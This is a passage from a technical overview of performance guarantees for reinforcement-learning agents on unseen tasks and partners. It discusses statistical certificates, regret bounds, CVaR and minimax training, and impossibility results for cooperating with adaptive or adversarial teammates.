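In practice, the manufacturer must estimate performance from a limited number of test runs. The certificate that Schnitzer and colleagues propose accounts for the resulting uncertainty and for the limited number of tasks.

The first step is to run the policy $m$ times in each sampled task and compute a lower confidence bound, $\tilde{J}$, on its expected performance there. The bound may be too high with probability at most $\beta$. If each run gives a score between $a$ and $b$, and $\hat{J}$ is the average score, one valid choice is

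$$\tilde{J} = \hat{J} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2m}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.0001$, the lower bound is 0.88 for a robot that succeeds in 950 of 1,000 runs, but 0.74 for one that succeeds in 95 of 100. For their experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues use tighter formulas, one of which gives a smaller margin when the scores vary little.

The second step turns these bounds into a statement about new tasks. The user fixes a required level $B$ and counts the $k$ tasks whose lower bounds fall below it. The other $n-k$ tasks appear to pass, but some of their bounds may be wrong. Requiring all of them to be right at once would be too strict, so the theorem requires only that at least $K$ are. Write $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ for the number of successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $p$. The certified failure rate $\varepsilon$ is the solution of

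$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n-k,\,1-\beta) \geq K] - \Big(1-\frac{\delta}{n+1}\Big) = \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\varepsilon) \leq n-K].$$

The first term is the probability that enough of the bounds are right. The right-hand side is the probability of at most $n-K$ failures among the sampled tasks if the true failure rate were $\varepsilon$. Dividing $\delta$ by $n+1$ lets the user try every $K$ and keep the one that gives the smallest $\varepsilon$. The theorem then guarantees, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the policy's expected performance reaches $B$ on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of new tasks.

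The table shows the failure rates that this equation gives when every lower bound is above $B$, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, next to those from the simpler formula.

| Sampled tasks | Exact performance known | Performance estimated from runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 11.8% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| 250 | 1.8% | 5.9% |

For 250 tasks, the freedom to choose $K$ afterwards accounts for an increase from 1.8% to 4.0%, and the rest of the increase comes from allowing for wrong bounds. The chance that all 250 bounds are right is 97.5%, which is too low for a 99% certificate, so the best choice is $K = 248$, which allows for two wrong bounds.

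### What the certificate assumes

The sampled tasks must be independent draws from the distribution that new tasks will come from, and the runs within each task must also be independent. The policy must already be fixed, because it might do better on tasks used in training than on new ones. The user must choose $B$ and $\beta$ without looking at the test runs. For tasks that never end, a score computed from the part observed so far must not exceed the final score. This holds for a score that records whether the robot has reached the goal yet, but not for a total that later penalties could reduce.

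The guarantee covers average performance within a task, so a robot required to succeed 90% of the time can pass and still fail at one meal in ten. If it reaches that rate in at least 94% of new kitchens, its first meal in a new kitchen succeeds with a probability of at least $0.94 \times 0.9$, or about 85%. Schnitzer and colleagues also consider certifying the next episode directly. The evaluator then needs only one run per task and sees its result, so the simpler formula applies. With this formula, 250 successes in 250 different kitchens would limit the chance of failure in the next kitchen's first episode to 1.8%. Further runs in the same kitchens would not improve this figure, because they are not independent draws of a kitchen and an episode.

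Either kind of certificate requires someone to measure reward or success during the test runs. Testing 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each takes 200,000 measurements, which is easy in a simulator but unrealistic in people's homes. Once the certificate exists, nobody needs to measure reward again unless the policy itself uses it.

### How tight the certificates were

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. In the simplest, an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges to reach its goal. They compared a policy that always goes left with one that always goes right, using 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each. The other three environments simulate two runners, Cheetah and Walker, whose mass and size vary, and a robot that has to visit some coloured zones while avoiding others. For these they tried several sample sizes, from 50 tasks with 100 runs each to 200 tasks with 1,000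 runs each.

Schnitzer and colleagues repeated each test ten times and compared the certificates with estimates of the true success rates from 10 million runs per environment. The reported certificates never exceeded these estimates, and they describe the two as close, particularly where the policy was very reliable. How close they are depends on the number of tasks. With only 50, the theorem can't certify more than about 80% of new tasks, even for a policy that never fails. More runs per task do not remove this limit.

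An earlier method by Schnitzer and two colleagues (2025) builds a model of the environment with a range for every transition probability. It requires a finite set of states and a known structure, and its bounds weaken as the model grows. On the bridge problem, the new certificates were tighter than those bounds with the same data, and the difference was larger on a bigger grid.

### What perfect training would buy

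A certificate evaluates a finished policy without showing how quickly an agent could adapt to a new task. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, study this question for an agent whose training has gone perfectly. The agent knows the dynamics and rewards of all $M$ possible tasks, but not which one it is in. Its regret over $H$ episodes is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[V_i^* - V_i(\pi_h)\big],$$

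where $V_i^*$ is the highest expected return in the actual task $i$ and $\pi_h$ is the agent's policy in episode $h$. The results are worst-case guarantees over the set of tasks.

Knowing all the tasks does not by itself make regret grow more slowly in the worst case. It still grows with $\sqrt{H}$, as it does for an ordinary RL algorithm that starts from nothing. Two tasks can be so similar that telling them apart takes nearly as long as learning from scratch, while the small difference between them still lowers the agent's reward in every episode.

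The guarantees improve if the tasks are separated, meaning that for any two tasks, some action in some state has outcome probabilities that differ by at least $\lambda$ in total. Suppose a stiff drawer opens on 70% of attempts in one kitchen and 50% in another. The chances of opening and of staying shut each differ by 0.2, so $\lambda$ is 0.4. The agent must also be able to reach such states within an episode reasonably often.

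Under these conditions, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues (2022) has a regret of order

$$\frac{T M^2 \log(MH)}{\lambda^4},$$

leaving out another logarithmic factor, where $T$ is the length of an episode. The algorithm picks two candidate tasks, tries the action that best distinguishes them many times, and discards the less likely candidate. After $M-1$ rounds only one candidate remains, and the agent follows the best policy for it. The factor $M^2$ arises because each round may require the agent to try up to $M$ different routes to the drawer, as it doesn't know which kitchen it is in.

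The algorithm already has each candidate's reward function and identifies the task from transitions alone, so it needs no reward feedback at test time. The theorem doesn't cover tasks that differ only in reward, such as the original lever machines or reward-mixing MDPs.

Mutti and Tamar's main new result is a lower bound on the regret. They construct tasks with two rows of doors. In the first row, one door is slightly better than the others, but finding it takes many attempts. Doors in the second row give less reward but quickly reveal the task. To do well in the long run, the agent has to open these lower-reward doors first. Its regret is then at least of order $TM\log(H)/\lambda$, so some dependence on the number of tasks is unavoidable if separation is the only assumption.

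The theorem applies only up to a fixed maximum $H$, and its constant factor shrinks as that maximum rises. It is therefore better evidence that regret grows with the number of tasks than that regret keeps growing with $\log H$. Mutti and Tamar call the existing algorithm nearly optimal, but with $M = 100$ tasks, the factors $M$ and $M^2$ differ by a factor of 100.

Further structure can make a task quicker to identify. If an online service knows that its users' tastes form five groups of 20, it can identify the group first and then the user. This replaces the factor $M^2 = 10{,}000$ with $5^2 + 20^2 = 425$. If every test rules out about half of the remaining candidates, about ten tests are enough to identify one of 1,000 tasks. It also helps if the agent can first run a few policies that reveal a lot in any task.

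These results guarantee little in the first few episodes, which matter most in few-shot meta-RL. With ten tasks and $\lambda = 0.4$, the factor $M^2/\lambda^4$ is about 3,900, even without the logarithms and constants. An agent can lose at most $T$ per episode, so the bound doesn't improve on this limit until several thousand episodes have passed. The analysis also assumes that training has recovered every task exactly, and Mutti and Tamar leave approximate knowledge to future work.

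### Training for the worst tasks

A designer can also change the training objective so that difficult tasks count for more. The most cautious choice is to maximise performance on the worst task, but this can be pointless if some task is hopeless whatever the agent does. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average performance on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks. CVaR is the ordinary average when $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

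A policy that scores 1 on 95% of tasks and 0 on the rest has a higher average score (0.95) than one that scores 0.9 on every task. But its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, the average over its worst tenth of tasks, is 0.5, because it scores 0 on half of those tasks and 1 on the other half. The second policy's CVaR is 0.9, so training to maximise this CVaR would favour the second policy.

Greenberg and colleagues' simplest method, CVaR-ML, samples a batch of tasks, runs the agent several times in each, and trains only on the tasks with the lowest average returns. They prove that the gradient of the CVaR objective is unbiased when computed from the true worst tasks. RL algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as a predicted return, from the actual return to make the gradient less noisy. When ordinary RL trains on the worst episodes, most baselines distort the gradient, and can even reverse its direction,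 because changing the policy changes how likely those episodes are. CVaR-ML avoids this distortion because it selects tasks instead of episodes, and the agent's policy doesn't affect how likely each task is. A designer can therefore use it with any standard meta-RL algorithm.

This theorem shows that training moves in the right direction on average, but not how far it will get, and it does not guarantee a minimum return on a new task. In experiments, CVaR-ML improved results on the worst tasks in a navigation problem but failed to learn anything in several harder control problems. One weakness is that it discards most of its data. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it trains on only five of every 100 sampled tasks.

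A second method, RoML, learns which tasks are difficult and samples them more often, so it doesn't have to discard the others. The designer must be able to choose the training tasks, as in a simulator. Greenberg and colleagues report that RoML consistently improved returns on difficult tasks in the control problems where CVaR-ML failed, and sometimes raised the average return across all tasks too. These improvements are experimental, but a manufacturer could train a policy with RoML and then use Schnitzer and colleagues' certificate to establish how often the policy reaches a required level of performance.

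### Training for a different mix of tasks

CVaR gives more weight to difficult tasks from the training distribution, but the distribution itself may change. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train agents for a whole neighbourhood of distributions. For a chosen distance $\epsilon$, they look for

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{q:\,D(p_{\text{train}} \,\|\, q) \leq \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim q}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \mathcal{M})\big],$$

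where $D$ measures how far the distribution $q$ is from the training distribution. The agent trains against an adversary that picks the worst distribution within that distance.

A larger neighbourhood makes the agent more robust but slower to adapt when the tasks are familiar. Suppose a goal is hidden in one of 20 places, ten common and ten rare, and the agent checks one place at random in each episode until it finds the goal. In training, the goal is in a rare place 2% of the time. The best search strategy for that distribution takes 12.8 episodes on average, but 25.1 if the goal is in a rare place 20% of the time at test time. A strategy prepared for 20% takes 18.0 episodes in that case, but 15.3 if the figure stays at 2%.

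Since the size of the change is unknown in advance, Ajay and colleagues' method, DiAMetR, trains several agents, each for a different size. At test time, it tries them on a series of new tasks and increasingly favours those that earn the highest returns. It uses reward both to adapt to each task and to choose among the agents. With enough trials, the selection converges to the best of these agents, but this does not guarantee that the agent performs well.

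Ajay and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the extra regret from preparing for the wrong amount of change, but only for a simple hidden-goal problem like the one above. If training never includes a rare place, an agent trained without robustness never looks there, so its extra regret is infinite. The result supports training several agents, but it does not guarantee how well DiAMetR's neural networks perform.

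In four simulated control environments, DiAMetR matched or outperformed the meta-RL methods RL², VariBAD and HyperX when the test distribution changed. As the change grew, DiAMetR's performance fell, but its advantage over the other methods increased. DiAMetR had 250 trials to choose an agent, and the researchers fine-tuned the other methods on the same number. A user with one new kitchen would not have a series of tasks like this for choosing an agent. Each result comes from only four training runs.

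### Where the next task comes from

All these approaches depend on a premise about where new tasks come from.

| Approach | What the theorem covers | Where new tasks must come from | Reward at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnitzer and colleagues' certificate | How often a policy falls below a required level | The distribution sampled for the certificate | Only if the policy uses it |
| Chen and colleagues' algorithm | Total regret | A known, finite set of separated tasks | Not needed |
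| CVaR-ML | The direction of training | The training distribution | Depends on the base method |
| DiAMetR | Extra regret in a simple search problem | A neighbourhood of the training distribution | Needed |

Ajay and colleagues observe in the published version of their paper that new tasks rarely come from the training distribution in practice. Their method weakens the assumption that they do, but still requires the shift in distribution to stay within a fixed range, set by $\epsilon$. When the shift introduces new tasks, the range also depends on a learned model that generates them. If that model can only vary the goal's location, no setting of $\epsilon$ will prepare the agent for a slippery floor.

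A user who knew how far the distribution might move could adjust the certificate. If the probability of any group of tasks changes by at most 10 percentage points, the failure rate can rise by at most 10 points, so a certified 5.9% becomes 15.9%. But the user would have to get this limit from another source, since 250 kitchens sampled this year provide no evidence about the appliances people will buy next year. Schnitzer and colleagues leave such changes to future work, including when a robot passes its tests in simulation and is then used in real homes.

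If someone could measure success in real homes, sampling those homes would remove the difference between simulation and reality, but early customers' homes might still differ from later customers' homes. Extending the certificate to partners would also require defining the population of partners to sample from.

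## Why guarantees for unseen partners are rare

A guarantee about unseen partners must specify which partners it covers, which strategy it compares the agent with, how long the agent has to adapt, and what the agent observes. In Charakorn and colleagues' lever game, an agent that sees its partner's pulls loses at most three points compared with an agent that knew the partner's three-pull pattern from the start. This guarantee holds for every partner with such a pattern, but it is trivial in a game of three rounds and fails if the agent sees only its own pulls. If the guarantee must also cover partners who pull levers at random, the agent can match those partners only a fifth of the time. No other agent could do better with them, so a guarantee on regret (the points lost relative to the comparison strategy) is still possible even though a guarantee on the score is not.

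### Counting a partner as a task

Schnitzer and colleagues can certify a policy for unseen kitchens without knowing how kitchens vary. The same certificate would work for partners if a partner could count as a task. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, describe how to make this conversion. If the partner chooses action $b$ with probability $\pi^b(b \mid h)$ after history $h$, one can average over its choices and treat the result as the dynamics of an environment in which the agent is alone:

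$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi^b(b \mid h)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

For example, a cook who puts a plate on the counter half the time can be modelled as a kitchen where a plate appears there half the time. The rewards convert in the same way. The cook may react to the robot, as long as the rule for reacting stays fixed and every episode starts afresh.

A manufacturer could therefore draw 250 partners at random, run the finished robot 1,000 times with each, and compute a certificate as before. The proof uses only the scores, so it holds whether they vary because of the stove or the cook. But the partners must be drawn independently from the population that the robot will work with, and that population must not change in response to the robot. Simulated partners can meet both conditions, but the certificate then covers only partners from the same simulator.

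### People as a random sample

People who volunteer to test a robot probably like robots more than the average customer does. Drawing names from the customer list would help if most of those chosen agree to take part. Testers may also resemble one another. If all 250 work in 25 offices and colleagues share exactly the same habits, the manufacturer has only 25 independent draws. Even if the robot's exact performance with each tester were known and always good enough, the certified failure rate would be 16.8% instead of 1.8%.

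Repeated runs are a further problem because people, unlike simulated partners, remember earlier runs. By the hundredth meal, a tester may have learned to work around the robot's weaknesses, and the average over all the meals would then overestimate how well the robot would do with someone new.

The manufacturer could get around this by treating a tester's first 50 meals as one run with a single score. Anything the tester learns during those meals then happens within the run and doesn't invalidate the proof. Each person contributes only one run, so the manufacturer can use the simpler certificate for the next episode. If the run was satisfactory for all of 250 independently drawn people, the manufacturer could be 99% confident that it would be unsatisfactory for at most 1.8% of new customers. The test would take 12,500 meals, and the certificate would cover only a customer's first 50.

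Such rearrangements don't help if the population responds to the policy. In Xie and colleagues' example, a driver follows an autonomous car that brakes for no reason, and overtakes it the next time. If thousands of these cars are on the road, drivers may learn from others that the cars always give way, and cut in front of the first one they meet. A certificate issued before the launch is based on how drivers behaved then. The manufacturer can repeat the tests every year, but if it also updates the cars, it has to certify a new policy, and drivers will respond to that one too.

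### One wrong first move

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, do without a population and ask for a worst-case guarantee. Two players, Alice and Bob, choose actions at the same moment, over and over without end. Alice knows the payoff for every pair of actions and sees what Bob has done so far, but she doesn't know his strategy $\phi$. Her own strategy is $\pi$, and $E$ is a set of simple alternatives called experts, each of which always takes the same action here. Her adaptive regret is

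$$\max_{e \in E} V(e,\phi) - V(\pi,\phi),$$

where $V$ is the average payoff per round in the long run. The comparison takes into account how Bob would have responded if Alice had followed expert $e$ from the first round.

In their example, Alice can play left or right, and Bob has a third, safe option. The table gives Alice's payoff.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right | Bob plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
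| Alice plays left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two "grim trigger" strategies. In the first, he plays left as long as Alice does, but if she ever plays right, he plays safe for the rest of the game. The second strategy swaps left and right. Alice could earn 2 per round with either strategy if she knew which one Bob was following.

She has to make her first move without knowing which Bob she faces. If she plays left first with probability $p$, and repeats her first move from then on, she averages $2p + (1-p) = 1+p$ with the first Bob and $2-p$ with the second. Raising one average lowers the other, so her best hedge is $p = 1/2$, which gives her an average of 1.5 with either Bob and a regret of 0.5. Bob's first move tells her which Bob he is, but half the time she has already lost his cooperation permanently.

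External regret, a more common measure, would not capture this loss because it is calculated as if Bob's actions would have been the same whatever Alice did. Once Bob plays safe, left and right both give Alice a reward of 1, so Alice has no external regret in the long run.

Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim triggers may seem unrealistic between partners who want to cooperate. They still find it reasonable to imagine someone falling back on a safe but inferior routine because a new partner behaved unexpectedly at first.

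### Partners who forgive

One could restrict the guarantee to partners who forgive early mistakes. Bob is flexible if every expert $e$ has a long-run average payoff $\mu_e$ and there are constants $c$ and $r > \tfrac14$ such that, after any history $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\text{average payoff over } s \text{ rounds of } e - \mu_e\big| \;\Big|\; h\Big] \leq c\,s^{-r}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $r = \tfrac12$, 100 rounds are enough to estimate $\mu_e$ to within 0.1 on average, and 10,000 rounds to within 0.01. These numbers don't depend on what has happened earlier in the game, so Alice can try out each expert and trust the resulting estimate. The strategic experts algorithm (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) tries out experts for longer and longer stretches. If her partner is flexible, it guarantees that Alice has no adaptive regret.

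But this class excludes some ordinary learners. In fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, Bob counts how often Alice has taken each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. If Alice has played left 100 times, Bob keeps playing left until she has played right more than 100 times. If she tries right for 50 rounds, she earns nothing, although playing right permanently would eventually bring her average up to 2. After 10,000 rounds of left, she would wrongly conclude that right earns nothing even from a trial of 9,000 rounds. No trial length is long enough for every history, so fictitious play is not flexible.

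Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a wider class. Bob is open-ended if each expert has the same long-run average after every history:

$$V(e,\phi \mid h) = \mu_e \quad \text{for all } h.$$

An open-ended Bob always forgives eventually, but may take longer as the game goes on. Every flexible partner is open-ended, and so is fictitious play in any fully cooperative game with a finite number of actions.

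### Waiting just longer than Alice

Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem shows that open-endedness is not enough. For any $N \geq 3$, there is a game with $N$ actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a finite set of experts, such that for every learning algorithm Alice could use, some open-ended Bob gives her an adaptive regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2.$$

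The number $\delta$ comes from the proof and can be arbitrarily close to zero. As $\delta$ shrinks, the bound approaches 0.32 with ten actions and about 0.06 with three. This limit rises towards 0.5 as the number of actions grows. The proof uses a lever-matching game with a payoff of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With ten levers, Alice could earn 1 per round in the long run by staying with the right lever, but her algorithm earns at most about 0.68.

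The proof starts from how Alice would behave if Bob pulled levers at random. If she is certain to settle on one lever eventually, there is a round $\tau$ by which she has almost certainly done so. At least one of the ten levers, say lever 7, is her final choice no more than 10% of the time. Bob pulls at random until round $\tau$. After that, he pulls lever 7 whenever Alice pulled it in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. Alice would earn 1 per round by staying with lever 7. But if she has settled on lever 3, she matches Bob a tenth of the time, just as she would with a random partner, and never finds out that lever 7 would earn more. Including the chance that she settled on lever 7, her average reward is at most about 0.2 per round.

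Or she might never settle. Bob knows her algorithm, so each time she turns to a new lever, he can predict how long she is likely to stay with it. He pulls at random for that long and starts to match her only if she stays longer. Any lever would earn 1 per round if she kept to it for good, but she nearly always gives up first and averages about 0.1. More patience wouldn't help, because Bob would wait longer too. His predictions can be wrong, so he makes each one more certain than the last, which keeps the chance that any of them fails below $\delta$.

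Alice could also decide at random whether to settle. If $\gamma$ is the probability that she never settles, the first Bob gives her a regret of at least $0.8-\gamma$ and the second at least $0.9\gamma$, ignoring $\delta$. Raising $\gamma$ lowers the first bound but raises the second. They are equal at a regret of about 0.38, slightly above the 0.32 from the theorem's simpler formula.

More reward information would not show her how Bob would behave if she stayed with a lever for longer. She already knows the payoff table and sees every action, so she can calculate what she earned in each round and what any other lever would have earned in that round. On the two-lever machine, the agent could learn everything it needed from a single reward because the machine did not respond to how the agent played. More time would not help her either, since the game already goes on forever.

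Loftin and Oliehoek also try a more lenient measure of regret, which compares Alice with what each expert would earn if an adversary had first chosen her actions for a while. This excludes mistakes that nobody could undo. In the grim-trigger game, her regret falls from 0.5 to −0.5, since even the best expert earns only 1 after the trigger. But with an open-ended Bob, early mistakes don't reduce what Alice can earn in the long run, so both measures give the same regret and the bound still holds.

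Some of the Bobs in the theorem may not be programs that a computer could run, because if Alice may or may not settle, Bob's calculation of how long she will stay with a lever might never finish. Whether a computable algorithm could guarantee no regret with every computable open-ended partner remained an open question in the paper. Bob's calculation does finish for algorithms that never settle, including the strategic experts algorithm and two others with similar guarantees, so an ordinary program could defeat all three.

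### Guarantees for narrower classes

The known guarantees avoid the theorem by excluding partners like these. The 2005 algorithm "follow or explore" relaxes flexibility slightly by letting the necessary trial length grow, but only more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. After 10,000 rounds the fourth root is 10, whereas a partner using fictitious play may need 10,000 rounds to switch actions.

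Other results assume that the partner's memory is limited. If Bob's behaviour depends only on Alice's last $k$ actions, any mistake she makes stops affecting him after $k$ rounds. With ten levers and $k = 3$, he could respond differently to each of 1,000 recent sequences, which is a large number but a fixed one. This assumption excludes grim triggers, which punish a single mistake forever, and fictitious play, which counts every action since the start.

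Targeted learning, which Powers and Shoham proposed in 2004, turns this kind of restriction into a general requirement. The designer names a target class of partners, and the agent must eventually play optimally with every member of it. In their 2005 paper, the target class was partners with limited memory. According to Loftin and Oliehoek, the difficulty is naming a class that includes partners who are themselves learning.

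This difficulty is worse for Bayesian agents. In rational learning, a framework from 1993, each player holds a prior over the other's strategies and plays the best response to it. Alice's prior must give some probability to the strategy Bob uses. But Bob's strategy depends on his beliefs about Alice, and her strategy depends on her prior. She would therefore have to know his beliefs about her before choosing her own beliefs about him.

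### When the library contains the right type

A designer can avoid this circularity by assuming that partners come from a fixed library of types. Mirsky and colleagues note that type-based methods typically assume that a teammate's type doesn't change and that the library represents it well. Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule guarantees good predictions. With 32 equally likely types, the agent's overall forecast assigns any sequence of events at least 1/32 of its probability under the true type. This factor doesn't change with the length of the game, so the agent can't keep predicting worse than it would if it knew the true type.

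Good predictions do not guarantee a good score. Suppose Alice's library contains only the two grim-trigger Bobs. She identifies her partner after one round and predicts him perfectly from then on, but no strategy can average more than 1.5 across the two. To guarantee a good score, the type-based approach needs a forgiving partner as well as a complete library.

ATPO, the method from *Making Friends in the Dark* for agents that see neither rewards nor their teammates' actions, comes with a bound of its own. Let $L_t(p_t)$ be the value that ATPO can expect to lose at step $t$ by acting on its belief $p_t$ instead of taking the best action for the true model. The proof compares this with the loss from any fixed mixture $q$ of the models in the library. For every $\eta > 0$, ATPO's loss at step $t$ exceeds the mixture's by at most

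$$\frac{D_t}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big)^2.$$

Here $D_t$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from $q$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. (The paper then adds up the steps, but its final formula combines coefficients from two different choices of $\eta$, so it does not follow from this one.)

The most useful choice of $q$ puts all the weight on the true model, $m^*$. If the solution stored for that model is exact, the mixture itself loses nothing, and the divergence becomes $\ln(1/p_t(m^*))$. With the best $\eta$, ATPO's total loss over $T$ steps is then at most

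$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ln\frac{1}{p_t(m^*)}}.$$

If ATPO's belief in the true model quickly approaches certainty, the sum stops growing and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If the belief stays at 50%, the bound permits an average loss of about 59% of the largest possible loss, however long the agent acts. The proposition therefore guarantees that ATPO does well once it has identified the true model, but doesn't guarantee that ATPO will identify it. In experiments where the library always contained the true model, ATPO usually identified it within a few steps.

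### A game against the choice of partners

A designer may have a set of training partners without knowing how common each kind will be. Villin and colleagues imagine an opponent who decides this. The designer chooses a policy $\pi$, and the opponent chooses the probability $\beta(\sigma)$ of each scenario $\sigma$, which is a line-up of partners from a finite set:

$$\max_\pi \min_\beta \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi,\sigma).$$

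$U(\pi,\sigma)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in scenario $\sigma$. Because the opponent can put all the probability on the policy's worst scenario, the solution is the policy with the highest worst-case expected return. Villin and colleagues call this minimax-Bayes and show that the game has a well-defined value when the environment and the number of steps are finite. The solution's expected return is at least this value with any mixture of the training partners.

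For the two grim-trigger Bobs, the solution is for Alice to toss a coin, which gives her an expected reward of about 1.5 per round in a long game. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the set of partners is finite and the guarantee is only that no other policy has a better worst case, not that Alice does as well as she would if she knew her partner.

A hopeless partner, with whom the agent scores equally badly whatever it does, makes this objective pointless, just as a hopeless task does. Villin and colleagues therefore also minimise the worst-case regret, because the regret with such a partner is always zero. This requires finding the best response to every training partner, which takes a lot of computation.

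They first tested both versions on three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where exact calculation is possible. In each round, both players get 4 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agents trained with nine partners, including one that always defects and one that cooperates until the other player defects. The table gives results for 512 unseen partners whose behaviour was close to the training partners'.

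| What training aimed for | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Best average over an equal mixture | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

The first policy mostly defects, because its worst training partner always defects and limits it to 3 points. Its largest regret is higher than random play's. Two copies of a policy that always defects earn 3 points each, while two cooperating copies would earn 12 each, which would account for the regret of 9. Villin and colleagues explain that the opponent kept choosing the defector, so the policy rarely trained with cooperative partners and didn't learn how to respond to them.

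They also extend the guarantee to partners outside the training set. Suppose that every new line-up is within distance $\epsilon$ of one in training, where the distance adds up the differences in action probabilities in the state where they are largest. The worst-case score can then fall by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon\, T^2 \rho_{\max},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\rho_{\max}$ the largest reward per step. The number of steps is squared because a small difference in behaviour affects the current reward and also every situation that follows.

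In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, $\epsilon$ was 0.5, so the permitted drop is $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 \times 9 \times 5 = 11.25$. The guaranteed score before the drop was only 3.00, and no score can be below zero, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for these 512 partners and the results in the table are purely experimental. The bound would limit the drop to 1 point only if a new partner's chance of cooperating were within about 2 percentage points of a familiar partner's. The bound weakens rapidly in longer games. With 1,000 steps and a largest reward of 20, moving 1 percentage point of probability from one action to another permits a drop of 200,000, ten times the most that the agent could earn.

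In a second test, agents cooked soup in two kitchens, with ten training partners and ten unseen partners from a separate training run. The minimax policy, which was trained for the worst case, had a lowest score of 225 with its training partners and 66 with the unseen ones. The policy trained on an equal mixture had lowest scores of 97 and 34. Minimax training roughly doubled the lowest score with both groups, but the policy's score with training partners poorly predicted its score with new ones.

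It also had the higher average with the training partners, 267 against 210, although the other method optimises for an equal mixture of those partners. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting mixture of partners worked like a curriculum and made learning faster. If so, part of the benefit comes from easier training and has little to do with the guarantee. The guarantee applies to an exact solution of the game, not to a neural network trained for a limited time. Each result comes from three training runs.

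| Approach | Partners it covers | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Schnitzer and colleagues' certificate, applied to partners | Random draws from a population that does not respond | A required score with most new partners |
| Strategic experts | Flexible partners | No adaptive regret in the long run |
| Targeted learning | A class named in advance | Optimal play eventually |
| ATPO | Teammates in its library | Little loss once it has identified the right model |
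| Minimax-Bayes | A finite training set, and very similar partners | The best possible worst-case score |

### Are the worst partners realistic?

In the impossibility proof, Bob defeats Alice by studying her algorithm and outwaiting her. A partner who wants the team to succeed has no reason to do this. Loftin and Oliehoek think that guarantees should rule out such behaviour by assuming that Bob adapts rationally, and they sketch two ways to define rational adaptation.

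In the first, Bob chooses the strategy that does best given his beliefs about Alice, and if several do equally well, he takes the simplest. If he is sure that Alice will always play left, he doesn't choose a grim trigger, because always playing left earns the same and is simpler. If he thinks she is equally likely to always play left or always play right, a strategy that responds to her is worth the extra complexity.

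The second definition limits how far Bob reasons about Alice. A level-0 player does not adapt, a level-1 player adapts to level-0 players, and each higher level responds to the ones below. A guarantee could then cover every partner up to some level, without limiting how much Bob remembers. Loftin and Oliehoek leave finding algorithms with guarantees under either definition to future work.

If Alice knows that Bob uses fictitious play, she can pick any lever and keep pulling it. He will eventually match her every time, so her long-run regret is zero. Yet the guarantee for flexible partners doesn't cover him, and the class of open-ended partners includes both him and the Bob who outwaits her. A more useful class would include him but exclude the Bob who outwaits her. Requiring partners to be rational may not exclude every difficult one, though. Someone who has concluded from a bad start that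 the robot is incompetent may be rational to stop relying on it, and the robot then gets no chance to show otherwise.

### Teammates who want the team to fail

The argument that worst cases are too pessimistic depends on partners being cooperative, which is also one of the three assumptions Mirsky and colleagues use to define ad hoc teamwork. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly object in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) that agents in power grids or traffic would be exposed to people who want to subvert them, and that an adversary might secretly control one member of a team.

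An adversary can look like an unskilled partner. When a cook drops an onion, the robot should help if the cook is clumsy, but keep the cook away from the stove if the cook did it on purpose. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an agent may have to treat these two kinds of partner differently. They say a formal treatment would have to specify how often adversaries join the team, how much they differ from one another, and how the reward should depend on their number and type. Their position paper sets out the problem but proves no theorems.

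Each existing guarantee becomes weaker or harder to apply once saboteurs are possible. A designer can add saboteurs to the training set of a minimax method, but if one of them can ruin every dish, the best worst-case score is zero and any policy achieves it. Minimising regret avoids this problem, but it protects the robot only from the kinds of sabotage the designer has thought of. A certificate based on random draws is valid only if the people sampled behave the same way during the tests as they do afterwards, and a saboteur who knows about the tests can cooperate until they end.
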